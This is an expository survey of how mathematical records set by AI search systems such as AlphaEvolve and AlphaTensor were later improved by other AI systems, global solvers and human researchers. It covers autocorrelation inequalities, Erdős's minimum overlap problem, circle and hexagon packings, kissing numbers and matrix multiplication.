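A lower score is better this time. The heights 2 and 1 score 2 × 2 × 4/9, or about 1.778, and the heights 8, 4 and 3 score about 1.707. Continuing the same pattern of heights brings the score towards π/2, about 1.5708, which again is not the optimum. According to Georgiev and colleagues, ten well-chosen steps are enough to score lower than π/2.

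In 2009, Matolcsi and Vinuesa lowered the bound to about 1.5099. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053 in May 2025. It reached 1.5032 in November, after Georgiev and colleagues told it about a Newton-type method from Matolcsi and Vinuesa's paper. With the cheapest language model and many runs, beating the 2009 bound cost a few dollars in model use.

Damek Davis asked in *Is AlphaEvolve problem B.1 hard?* whether conventional methods could have done as well. Georgiev and colleagues report that Davis tried a range of them very thoroughly and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's results. Other AI systems soon improved on them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that also trains its model during the search. The system reached only 1.50681 from scratch. Starting from AlphaEvolve's function saved nearly all the work and let it reach 1.50314, an improvement of 0.00003 over that function's bound.

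TTT-Discover started from random functions and reached 1.50286 in January 2026 with a 30,000-step function. Its early programs used gradient methods and got to about 1.510. Most of the progress from there to 1.504 came from linear programming, which optimises under linear constraints. The values of f ∗ f are quadratic in the step heights, but they become linear if one copy of f stays fixed while the other changes. Each constraint then keeps one point of the convolution below the peak. The last gains came from programs that dropped most of these constraints and focused on the points closest to the peak.

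Jaech and Joseph's method worked well on the second inequality but not on the first. They blame the search for locking on to the first peak it finds. This explanation is odd because both scores reward lowering the peak. A likelier reason is that the first score depends only on the highest point and the total, so a simple gradient pushes down one point at a time while others rise, whereas the second score depends on every point of the convolution.

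The effect of step count is harder to isolate here. *ThetaEvolve* reports that AlphaEvolve's November function has 600 steps, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues count 1,319. By either count, TTT-Discover used more than 20 times as many steps and lowered the bound by 0.0003. In March 2026, Together AI's agents lowered the bound from 1.50286290 to 1.50286286.

### Erdős's minimum overlap problem

In 1955 Paul Erdős asked how evenly one can spread the differences between two sets. The numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets A and B of equal size. Each k has a count, the number of pairs with a − b = k, where a is in A and b is in B. The aim is to choose the split that makes the largest count as small as possible. This minimum divided by n approaches a constant as n grows.

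*The minimum overlap problem revisited* (Haugland, 2016) uses a theorem of Peter Swinnerton-Dyer that allows A to be described by a step function instead of a list of its members. Each step's height is the share of numbers in that part of the range that belong to A, so the heights lie between 0 and 1, and they average ½. For n steps with heights hᵢ, *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the score as 2/n times the largest value, over all shifts k, of the sum of hᵢ(1 − hᵢ₊ₖ).

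Suppose A contains two-thirds of the lower half and one-third of the upper half. With no shift, the sum is ⅔ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9. A shift of one step gives ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 in one direction and ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9 in the other. The largest sum is 4/9 and the factor 2/n is 1, so the bound is 4/9, or about 0.444. According to the list of bounds in *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, Erdős had this value.

Haugland's *The minimum overlap problem* lists the best bound for various numbers of steps. It falls from 0.5 with one step to 0.4 with three, 0.3824 with ten and 0.380926 with 51. Going from 35 steps to 49 lowered the bound by only 0.000006, but two more steps lowered it by another 0.000038, so the search at 49 steps may well have missed a better function. Better search also mattered in 2016, when a 15-step function beat Haugland's 21-step record from 1996.

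| Published | Bound | Steps | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.380927 | 51 | Haugland |
| May 2025 | 0.380924 | 95 | AlphaEvolve |
| January 2026 | 0.380876 | 600 | TTT-Discover |
| March 2026 | 0.380871 | 600 | Together AI |

TTT-Discover's gain was 16 times AlphaEvolve's. Its function is asymmetric, unlike AlphaEvolve's, and has six times as many steps, so it is unclear whether the asymmetry or the extra steps led to the larger gain. Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) improved the bound further without adding steps.

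Repeated sampling was enough to beat AlphaEvolve's bound. As a comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the same model 25,600 independent attempts, with no training and no reuse of earlier solutions, and the best reached 0.380906, below AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the same procedure reached 1.51004, which was worse than the 2009 record. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) argues for simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, including these three.

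*A curated collection of optimization constants*, in a copy from late June 2026, lists slightly lower bounds again, 0.380868 for the overlap problem and 1.502862 for the first inequality. Its maintainers warn that they do not certify the entries. The collection's own log gives the second figure as 1.503871, which would be worse than the record at the time and is presumably a misprint. (The log also calls a new lower bound for the sum-difference constant, 1.1740744, an upper bound.)

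### How much room is left

| Constant | Record before AlphaEvolve | Record in June 2026 | Proven limit | Gap | Share of the earlier gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation | 0.88922 | 0.9626 | 1 | 0.037 | 66% |
| First autocorrelation | 1.50992 | 1.50286 | 1.28 | 0.223 | 3% |
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380868 | 0.379005 | 0.0019 | 3% |

The overlap record is within 0.5% of its proven limit, while the first autocorrelation record is about 17% above its own, mainly because the overlap problem has a stronger proven limit. Until 2022 that limit was 0.356393, proved by Leo Moser in 1959. *Erdős' minimum overlap problem* (White, 2022) raised it to 0.379005 by turning the question into a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve reliably. This removed 92% of the gap between the limit and the record, and White expected more computing time to raise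 the limit further. AI searches since then have together removed 3% of the remaining gap.

For the first inequality, Alexander Cloninger and Stefan Steinerberger proved a lower bound of 1.28 in 2017. The collection now lists 1.2802, along with an unverified claim of 1.292 from June 2026. If the claim holds, it narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds by 0.012, more than the 0.007 achieved by all searches since 2009 combined.

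AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover both started from scratch and ended within 0.0004 of each other. This suggests that the true constant is close to 1.50 and that the limit is weak, although agreement between searches has misled people on these problems before. Boyer and Li's program did not use Matolcsi and Vinuesa's function, but it found a convolution of almost the same shape with a score only 0.012 higher, and the record rose by another 0.06 within a year.

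For the second inequality, the limit of 1 follows from two lines of algebra that use nothing specific to convolutions. Matolcsi and Vinuesa believed that the true constant is smaller, but nobody has proved it. If f could take negative values, the constant would be exactly 1. The best published scores fall short of 1 by 0.097 at 50 steps, 0.073 at 559, 0.059 at 2,399 and 0.039 at 50,000. The gap shrinks by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in steps. If it kept shrinking at that rate, the constant would be 1, but a constant of 0.98 would fit the four scores almost as well, particularly since they come from different searches and none is known to be the best for its number of steps.

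## Packings and point sets solved with general-purpose optimisers

AlphaEvolve also set records in geometry, in problems that ask for the best arrangement of shapes or points:

- placing 26 or 32 circles of any size in a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible
- packing 11 or 12 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon
- placing 16 points in the plane, or 14 in space, so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them is as low as possible
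- placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, a version of Heilbronn's problem
- fitting 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch it

*Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, January 2026) applied two existing *global solvers*, FICO Xpress and SCIP, to problems of the first three kinds. Global solvers are general-purpose optimisation programs that search for solutions and also compute proven limits. The two solvers beat AlphaEvolve's values for 32 circles, both hexagon problems and both sets of points. For the step functions, by contrast, the records and the limits mostly came from different people using different methods.

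Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and the other three are affiliated with the Zuse Institute Berlin, which develops SCIP. These ties are a reason to be cautious about their remarks on how fast and easy the software is, but not about the records, because they checked those with AlphaEvolve's published validation code.

### Circle packing as a list of conditions

To use a solver, one writes down the problem instead of a search procedure. Let circle i have its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ. Packing n circles into a unit square then means maximising

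r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

subject to

- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles.

The first line keeps each circle inside the square. The second keeps the centres of any two circles at least as far apart as the sum of their radii, so they don't overlap. With 32 circles there are 96 unknowns and 496 pairs.

With a general-purpose optimiser, a small change to the problem needs only a small change to the conditions. A magazine article from INFORMS (2026) notes that replacing the square with any rectangle of perimeter 4 adds one unknown, the width, and one constraint. A search program written for the square might need major revision to handle the same change.

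For two circles, the conditions can be solved by hand. If s = r₁ + r₂, the first line implies that the centres are at most 1 − s apart both horizontally and vertically, so the second line requires s² ≤ 2(1 − s)². This gives s ≤ 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Two touching circles in opposite corners reach this total, so it is the optimum.

Hexagons take more work because they can also turn. Each side of a hexagon gives a linear inequality that holds for every point in its interior, so a pair of hexagons has 12 inequalities. Berthold and colleagues' model gives each inequality a weight of zero or more, and the 12 weights add up to 1. If the weighted inequalities add up to an impossible statement such as 0 > 0, no point can lie inside both hexagons. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever two hexagons do not overlap. For 11 hexagons, the solver has to find 660 weights along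 with the positions and angles.

### Branch and bound

The optimum is at least as good as any valid packing already found. To prove a limit on how good a packing can be, a solver uses a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows every valid packing and some invalid ones. The best solution of the relaxation is at least as good as the best packing, so no valid packing can beat its value.

In the circle problem, the difficult terms are the squared distances. Let d be the horizontal distance between two centres, counted as negative if the second is to the left of the first. A simple relaxation replaces d² with a straight line that never falls below it. If d can be anything from −1 to 1, that line is constant at 1, so two circles in the same place count as a full unit apart. All 32 circles can then be centred in the middle of the square with radius ½, which gives a limit of 32 × ½ = 16.

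The solver improves this limit by *branching*, which splits the problem into two parts, one with d between −1 and 0 and the other with d between 0 and 1. In the second part the straight line is d itself, so two centres with d = 0 no longer count as separated horizontally. Each part has its own limit, and the higher of the two is a limit for the whole problem. In the *bounding* step, the solver discards any part whose limit is no higher than the best total found so far, because that part can't contain a better packing.

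When no parts are left, the solver has proved that its best packing is optimal. The proof has to cover every possibility, as in the exhaustive search for AlphaDev's sorting programs, but here each discarded part contains infinitely many packings. If time runs out first, the solver reports its best packing, the current limit and the gap between them.

A limit of 16 is far above any total that 32 circles can reach, and branching lowers it only gradually. In a sequel, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, give a much better one that needs no branching. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so πΣrᵢ² ≤ 1. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal. Therefore

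r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ √(n/π),

which is about 3.192 for 32 circles. The limit is fairly close to the record because the circles in good packings are similar in size and cover most of the square. No packing can reach it, though, since circles always leave some of the square uncovered.

Branching also has to deal with many copies of the same packing, because 32 circles can be numbered in 32! ways. Numbering the shapes from left to right removes most of the copies, but when Berthold and colleagues added such rules to their polygon problems, the best solutions got worse in 539 cases and better in only two. Adding a redundant condition did help. It stated that the polygons' centres must be at least a certain distance apart, which is already true of any polygons that don't overlap. Leaving it out made 187 solutions worse and only four better.

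### What the solvers found

The table gives AlphaEvolve's values and the best solver values from the two papers. Higher is better for circles, and lower is better for hexagons and points.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | Simple proven limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles, total radius | 2.63598 | No improvement reported | 2.87681 | 0.241 |
| 32 circles, total radius | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 3.19154 | 0.252 |
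| 11 hexagons, side of container | 3.93010 | 3.92451 | 3.31662 | 0.608 |
| 12 hexagons, side of container | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 3.46410 | 0.478 |
| 16 points in the plane, squared ratio | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 9 | 3.889 |
| 14 points in space, squared ratio | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 1.98850 | 2.177 |

The limits for hexagons also come from area. A hexagon of side R has R² times the area of a hexagon of side 1, so R must be at least √n to fit n of them. For more than five polygons, branching generally did not improve on this limit.

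The January paper gives no limits for the point problems, but a similar argument provides one. If we scale the plane so that the smallest distance between points is 1 and the largest is D, circles of radius ½ around the 16 points don't overlap and together form a region no more than D + 1 across. A circle has the largest area of any region that wide, so 16 ≤ (D + 1)² and D is at least 3. The same argument with spheres gives the limit for 14 points in space.

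The solvers closed only 0.9% of the gap for 11 hexagons, 0.6% for 32 circles and less than 0.1% in each of the other three cases. They did not prove any of these arrangements optimal, and the sequel four months later improved their January value for 11 hexagons from 3.92485 to 3.92451.

Neither paper gives a running time for each record. In January, Berthold and colleagues described the running times as "seconds or minutes". The sequel reports that the solvers typically took 3.1 seconds for circles in a square and about 18 minutes for polygons to come within 1% of a known value. But AlphaEvolve's values for 32 circles and 11 hexagons are within 0.2% of the solvers', so coming within 1% is much easier than beating AlphaEvolve. The reported times also exclude a preliminary search in the Xpress runs, typically set to 5,000 seconds (83 minutes).

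That preliminary search ran a local optimiser from many random starting points. A local optimiser makes small adjustments to a solution until they stop improving it, and does not compute a bound on how good any solution could be. Berthold and colleagues often got better results when they gave the global solver a solution found this way. Some of the credit for the records therefore belongs to ordinary repeated local search rather than branch and bound.

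AI systems use local optimisers too. Both papers mention OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. For the problem of packing 26 circles, its language model eventually wrote a program that calls a standard local optimiser from the SciPy library.

The sequel also beat records that people had set long before AlphaEvolve. It improved a 1998 packing of 11 cubes in a larger cube and many polygon packings from between 2002 and 2022. It also found smaller ellipses that hold 9 and 15 equal circles, on a list whose last new entry was from 2007. A record may stand for 20 years only because few people have tried to beat it.

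### New arrangements and extra decimal places

GigaEvo, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, may not have improved on AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles, because the two published totals could describe the same packing. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports a total radius of 2.636 and says that this slightly surpasses AlphaEvolve's 2.635. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve's total as 2.635983085, which is 2.635 when cut off after three decimals and 2.636 when rounded.

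The January solver paper reports a larger total for 26 circles, 2.63930, but for a rectangle of perimeter 4. The square is one such rectangle, so the best total for rectangles can't be lower than the best total for the square. The agents on EinsteinArena had not improved AlphaEvolve's total for the square by May 2026.

Bianchi and colleagues count 21 circles in a rectangle among EinsteinArena's 11 new records because the total rose from AlphaEvolve's 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. This gain of about 0.0000001 most likely comes from computing the same arrangement more precisely. They also list a new record for 16 points in the plane, with a squared ratio of 12.889230 compared with AlphaEvolve's 12.889266. They do not mention the 12.88924 that the solvers reached in January, which may be their value rounded up.

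Running a local optimiser from the old solution can test whether an arrangement is new. If the optimiser reaches the new value through small adjustments, the old solution was the same arrangement, not fully optimised. If it stops short, the new arrangement is probably different. Neither solver paper reports this test for AlphaEvolve's solutions. The gains of 0.0016 for 32 circles and 0.0056 for 11 hexagons are large enough that the arrangements probably differ. The other three gains are below 0.0003 and could be refinements.

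A tiny gain may also come from slightly violating the problem's conditions. Solvers usually allow violations of up to about one part in a million, and their solutions tend to use this allowance to improve the score. Berthold and colleagues therefore tightened the allowance to 10⁻⁸ and made the conditions slightly stricter than the problem requires. They then adjusted the results with high-precision arithmetic until every condition held exactly in an ordinary computer calculation. They note that this is still not a proof in exact arithmetic.

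### Where the optimum is known

For some smaller versions of these problems, the optimum has a proof.

| Problem | Sizes with a proven optimum | AlphaEvolve's records |
|---|---|---|
| Circles of any size in a square | A few trivial cases | 26 and 32 |
| Regular polygons in a regular polygon | 1 and 2, and several cases up to 5 | 11 and 12 |
| Points in the plane, distance ratio | Up to 7 | 16 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere | Dimensions 1–4, 8 and 24 | Dimension 11 |

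All of AlphaEvolve's records are for sizes where no optimum has been proven, because a proven optimum can't be improved. The records therefore can't show how often its best solution is optimal. Testing this would require running it on sizes where the optimum is known.

The solved cases show how weak the simple limits are. For two circles, the area limit is 0.798, but the optimum is 0.586. For seven points in the plane, the best arrangement is a regular hexagon with its centre, which has a ratio of 2, while the area argument gives only 1.65. Berthold and colleagues think that fitting 13 hexagons into one of side 4 is most likely optimal, but the limit is 3.606. Much of the gap for 11 and 12 hexagons may therefore be due to the weakness of the limit.

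Mathematicians have also found exact optimal packings for most cases of up to twenty equal circles in a square. Optimality is harder to prove when the circles can have different sizes, because the solver has to choose the radii as well as the positions.

In Heilbronn's problem, 11 points form 165 triangles, and the score is the area of the smallest one as a fraction of the container's area. AlphaEvolve's best arrangement scores 0.03652989, and the agents on EinsteinArena had not improved on it by May 2026. A simple upper bound is one ninth, or about 0.111, which is about three times the record. The bound holds because the region spanned by the points can be cut into at least nine non-overlapping triangles with the points as corners, so one of them has at most a ninth of the container's area.

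Global solvers are a natural tool for improving such limits. Berthold and colleagues cite first results on versions of Heilbronn's problem by Nathan Sudermann-Merx and by Monji, Modir and Kocuk. Sudermann-Merx's paper is about points in a square, and an optimum there would not settle AlphaEvolve's case, because the best arrangement depends on the container's shape.

### Spheres in eleven dimensions

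The *kissing number* of a dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three, though the three-dimensional case took more than two centuries to prove. Two spheres that touch the central one don't overlap if the directions to their centres are at least 60 degrees apart. A solution is therefore a list of directions, which can be checked by computing the angle between every pair.

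The kissing number problem in 11 dimensions is easy to write as a list of conditions, but it is too large for the approach that worked for circles. The 593 spheres have 6,523 coordinates and form 175,528 pairs. Berthold and colleagues cite it as an AlphaEvolve problem that is less well suited to solvers.

The record in 11 dimensions was 582 spheres for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in May 2025. The agents on EinsteinArena, which opened on 19 March 2026, started with 594 spheres that overlapped slightly and tried to remove the overlap. Several agents made small improvements to one arrangement, but the total overlap stayed near 0.156. An agent called alpha_omega_agents then submitted a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119, and others began refining that one instead.

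An agent called KawaiiCorgi turned the refinement into a least-squares problem, which computers can solve efficiently, and reduced its measure of error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The arrangement was still invalid because no overlap is allowed, however small. The agent then noticed that most inner products, which measure the angles between directions, were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It set them to exactly those whole numbers, which removed the remaining overlap and gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

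Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result. The same method reached 600 with little difficulty. The arrangements from 594 to 600 all shared 496 of their directions, which suggested an underlying structure. The agents reached 604 by searching a wider class of exact coordinates.

| Date | Spheres | Found by | Distance to the limit of 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2022 | 582 | – | 286 |
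| 2022 | 592 | Ganzhinov | 276 |
| May 2025 | 593 | AlphaEvolve | 275 |
| March to May 2026 | 594 | Agents on EinsteinArena | 274 |
| By May 2026 | 604 | Agents run by Bianchi and colleagues | 264 |

The limit of 868 comes from work by David de Laat and Nando Leijenhorst. *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) listed it beside the old record of 592 in November 2024, and it has not changed since. All the improvements since May 2025, most of them from the EinsteinArena agents, have added 12 spheres, or about 4% of the 276-sphere gap between Ganzhinov's record and the limit.

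Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that the record in 11 dimensions was still 604 spheres in late September 2026. By then, a system of AI agents called The Station had found more exact arrangements of 604 spheres and proved theorems about their structure, but it had not found an arrangement of 605. Yang and colleagues used another AI system, Qiushi Engine, to raise the records in 19 of the dimensions from 25 to 55.

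It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap of 264 spheres could be closed by finding better arrangements. Between dimensions 8 and 12, the proven limits in Cohn and Li's current table rise by 51% to 57% with each added dimension. The records rise less evenly, by 28%, 67%, 18% and 39%. The record is 92% of the limit in 10 dimensions but 70% in 11, so the 11-dimensional record may still be low. However, the true kissing numbers may also rise unevenly, because some dimensions allow unusually symmetric arrangements. In 8 dimensions, for example, a highly symmetric arrangement of 240 spheres reaches the limit.

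The record in 12 dimensions also rose after an AI search had failed to improve it. *GigaEvo* describes an attempt to beat 840 spheres that easily matched that number but did not exceed it. Cohn and Li's table now lists 841, from a construction by Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun.

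## What the cases share and where they differ

The AI records that were beaten lasted between three days and about a year, and the improvement that beat them was usually at least half as large as the AI system's own. In the table, the AI gain is the AI result's improvement on the earlier record, the next gain is the first later improvement under the same rules, and the gap is the distance from the current record to the proven limit. A dash means a figure is missing or doesn't apply.

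| AI record | Time to first improvement | AI gain | Next gain | Source of the next gain | Started from the AI solution? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 5×5 matrices modulo 2 | 3 days | 2 | 1 | Flip-graph search | Yes | 40 |
| AlphaEvolve, sums and differences | 8 days | 0.0138 | 0.0147 | One person's formula | No | 0.160 |
| AlphaEvolve, second autocorrelation | 1 month | 0.0070 | 0.0054 | Annealing and gradient ascent | No | 0.037 |
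| RXTX, real matrix times its transpose | 5 months | 4.9% | 3.0% | The same researchers and others | Unclear | Unknown |
| AlphaEvolve, 3×4×8 matrices | 5 months | – | 1 | Flip-graph search | No | – |
| AlphaEvolve, first autocorrelation | 6 months | 0.0046 | 0.0021 | AlphaEvolve, with an expert hint | Unclear | 0.223 |
| AlphaEvolve, minimum overlap | 8 months | 0.000003 | 0.000048 | TTT-Discover | Unclear | 0.0019 |
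| AlphaEvolve, 32 circles | 8 months | – | 0.0016 | Global solvers | No | 0.252 |
| AlphaEvolve, 11 hexagons | 8 months | – | 0.0053 | Global solvers | No | 0.608 |
| AlphaEvolve, spheres in 11 dimensions | 10–12 months | 1 | 1 | AI agents | Unclear | 264 |
| AlphaTensor, 4×4 matrices modulo 2 | Stands after 4 years | 2 | – | – | – | 13 |
| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 complex matrices | Stands after 17 months | 1 | – | – | – | 14 |
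| AlphaDev, sorting three values | Shortest possible under its rules | 1 | – | – | – | 0 |

Seven rows of the table give both the AI gain and the next gain. In six of them, the next gain ranged from just under half the AI gain to slightly more than it. For the overlap problem, it was 16 times as large. The table does not clearly show a breakthrough followed by a small improvement, which is how the blog post *Alpha Tensor* described the 5×5 schemes.

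The intervals start at publication, so some are misleading. DeepMind submitted the AlphaTensor paper in October 2021, a year before it appeared, so the 96-multiplication scheme may have been far more than three days old when it was beaten. Boyer and Li had their better step function six months before DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. A short interval mainly shows that someone already had a suitable method.

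### Starting from the AI solution

Having a published AI solution to start from explains the new record in the 5×5 case but few of the others. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 multiplications when they started from AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme, but only 97 when they started from the usual method. In five rows of the table, the search that set the new record did not use the AI solution.

AlphaEvolve's solutions have been less useful as starting points. Kauers and Wood also found another way to reach any improvements they made from its schemes. For the first autocorrelation inequality, *ThetaEvolve* describes a run that started from AlphaEvolve's function and lowered the bound by only 0.00003. The programs in that run mostly made small changes to the step heights, and the function may have been a local minimum, which small changes cannot improve much.

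A difference in how the two systems work may explain this. AlphaTensor builds a scheme move by move and never returns to adjust a finished one, so the first program to try small adjustments easily found improvements. AlphaEvolve's search programs receive the best construction found so far and score well only if they improve it. Georgiev and colleagues observed that the programs from late in a run often specialise in fine-tuning. AlphaEvolve had therefore usually tried small changes to a construction before DeepMind published it.

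### Lifting a limit on size or form

Some AI searches could not have reached the better solution because it was too large or had the wrong form for the search. The sum-difference bound is the clearest example, since AlphaEvolve had to list the elements of its set, while Gerbicz only had to count those in his. The step functions are a partial example. Later functions had more steps, but Jaech and Joseph also beat AlphaEvolve's bound for the second autocorrelation inequality with 50 steps, the same number AlphaEvolve had used.

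Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal tested this explanation directly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They used the uncertainty inequality, which concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into frequencies) can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, using a formulation from an older paper. Three other search methods, two of them very simple, also reached 0.3521 with that formulation. Gideoni and his colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. With the new formulation, all three methods lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

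This explanation fails for AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme, because its list of allowed coefficients included every value modulo 2. It also fails for the packings, because a packing of 32 circles is described by the same 96 coordinates and radii whether the search uses a language model or a global solver.

### Searches that suit the problem

Flip graphs suit matrix multiplication schemes, gradient methods suit step functions, and global solvers suit packings. These methods produced the next records for 5×5 and 3×4×8 matrix multiplication, the second autocorrelation inequality, and circle and hexagon packing.

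Georgiev and colleagues explain that a call to a language model takes vastly more compute than a small change to a construction, so a system that asks the model for each candidate may examine thousands or millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search. If scoring a candidate also takes little compute, they write, the "brute-force advantage of traditional methods can be hard to overcome". AlphaEvolve usually gets around this by having the model write a search program, which can then try millions of candidates without further calls.

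AI search is hard to separate from specialised search in these cases. AlphaEvolve's programs for the second autocorrelation inequality ended up using gradient methods, as Boyer and Li had, and TTT-Discover's programs for the first one used linear programming. General AI systems, rather than specialised ones, beat the records for the overlap bound and the 11-dimensional spheres.

The winning method can also look more suitable in hindsight than it was. Flip graphs looked ideal for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, but a similar search modulo 3 by Khoruzhii and colleagues only reduced the number of multiplications from 125 to 124. The standard flip-graph search also cannot find AlphaEvolve's known 48-multiplication schemes for 4×4 matrices.

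### New attention to an old problem

The sum-difference bound had stood for 18 years when AlphaEvolve improved it, and it was then improved twice more in under three weeks. Gerbicz and Zheng both mention AlphaEvolve in the titles of their papers, so its result almost certainly drew them to the problem. The test problems in the solver papers on circles and hexagons also came from AlphaEvolve's list.

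Kauers and Moosbauer's 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices borrowed the least from the AI result, because they used only the news from AlphaTensor that 49 was not the minimum. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that "we could have done that earlier" if they had known there was something to find. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the episode to the first mile run in under four minutes, after which other runners managed the same.

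Publicity explains the other cases less well. Kauers and Moosbauer were already searching for new schemes when the AlphaTensor paper appeared. Boyer and Li finished their search without knowing about AlphaEvolve, and the first improvement on RXTX came from work on language models.

People try a problem when it gets attention, but they also need a working method to succeed. Gerbicz had one for the sum-difference bound, and Kauers and Moosbauer were already running theirs.

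### How many AI records have fallen

A table of cases like the one above can't show how often AI records are beaten. People hear about the beaten records because successful attempts get published and failed ones usually don't. Estimating a rate requires a list of AI records chosen without regard to whether they were later beaten.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix formats, matching the best known count in 38 and improving it in 14. It fell short in the other two. Within about five months, Kauers and Wood lowered three of AlphaEvolve's counts, one of them only modulo 2, so their search beat at most three of the 14 improvements.

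On a separate list of just over 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for about 75% and improved it for about 20%, or roughly ten problems. Georgiev and colleagues later extended the list to 67 problems. They also found that AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered the best known solution, and they reported the problems where it did worse.

By the middle of 2026, eight of AlphaEvolve's nine original records had been beaten on the problems that Gideoni and his colleagues selected from analysis, combinatorics and geometry. The exception was the Heilbronn problem with 11 points in a triangle. They chose the problems to compare search methods, so they had no reason to prefer beaten records.

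Two of the eight records were beaten by very small margins. The squared distance ratio for 16 points went from 12.88927 to 12.88923. For 26 circles, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* gives AlphaEvolve's total radius as 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, reached 2.63598. Bianchi and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with 2.63598, probably from a later run.

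The counts of beaten records, eight of the nine problems and three of the 14 matrix schemes, cover different periods. In October 2025, five months after the announcement, only two of the nine records had clearly been beaten, the sum-difference bound and the second autocorrelation bound, and the 26-circle record possibly had been too. Two of nine is 22%, close to the 21% for the matrix schemes. With so few records the match means little, but it gives no reason to think that the matrix schemes were closer to their optimum. The later count of eight reflects another year of work, much of it by developers who use AlphaEvolve's problems to test new AI systems.

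In June, *MLEvolve* (2026) reported that the system MLEvolve achieved the best result on 11 of 15 AlphaEvolve tasks, compared with both sets of AlphaEvolve's results and three other systems. The count does not separate new records from ties, and the comparison leaves out conventional methods, so MLEvolve may have set fewer than 11 records.

AlphaTensor is harder to assess. It searched directly for schemes with sides from two to five, which gives 20 formats ignoring the order of the sides, and matched or improved the best known count for each. Fawzi and colleagues then combined the small schemes into larger ones and improved more than 70 formats with sides of up to 12. One good small scheme can improve many larger formats, so these are not 70 separate discoveries, and a later improvement to that scheme can beat many of the records at once. Counting the records that remain unbeaten would mean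 comparing every format with a current catalogue. Among the small formats modulo 2, the records for 5×5 and for 4×4 times 4×5 were beaten within three months, while the one for 4×4 has not been beaten.

### Records that still stand

In September 2026 Medley and colleagues still described 47 multiplications as the record for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. Starting from the usual method, their program reached 47 in eight of ten five-minute runs, and in all ten when it could also simplify larger groups of products. For 5×5 matrices the same program stopped about 15 multiplications above the record. Because the program reached 47 so regularly for 4×4 matrices and never went lower, there is some evidence that 47 is the minimum, or at least that finding 46 would need a different kind of search.

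FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, set an older record in 2023 when it found a *cap set* of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest known before that had 496, out of 6,561 possible points. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, where each point is a list of numbers, one for each dimension. The numbers are all 0, 1 or 2, and the arithmetic is modulo 3. In four dimensions, the 81 points correspond to the cards of the game SET, and the largest cap set corresponds to 20 cards that don't contain a set.

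FunSearch used a language model to write short functions that gave every point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. The result was always a valid cap set, so the search only had to find larger ones.

*FunSearch*, a June 2026 set of slides by Omar Fawzi, one of the system's developers, still gives 512 as the result. This is only modest evidence that the record stands, because a developer's talk is not a survey of later work. A simple upper limit is 1,620, because the eight-dimensional space divides into 81 parallel four-dimensional spaces that can each contribute at most 20 points. This limit is crude, so 512 could be close to the optimum or far below it.

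AlphaEvolve's result on MAX-4-CUT is newer. The task is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing one that is close enough to the best. An earlier proof established this for any guarantee above 0.9883 of the maximum number of links. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, reported a proof that lowers this threshold to 0.987.

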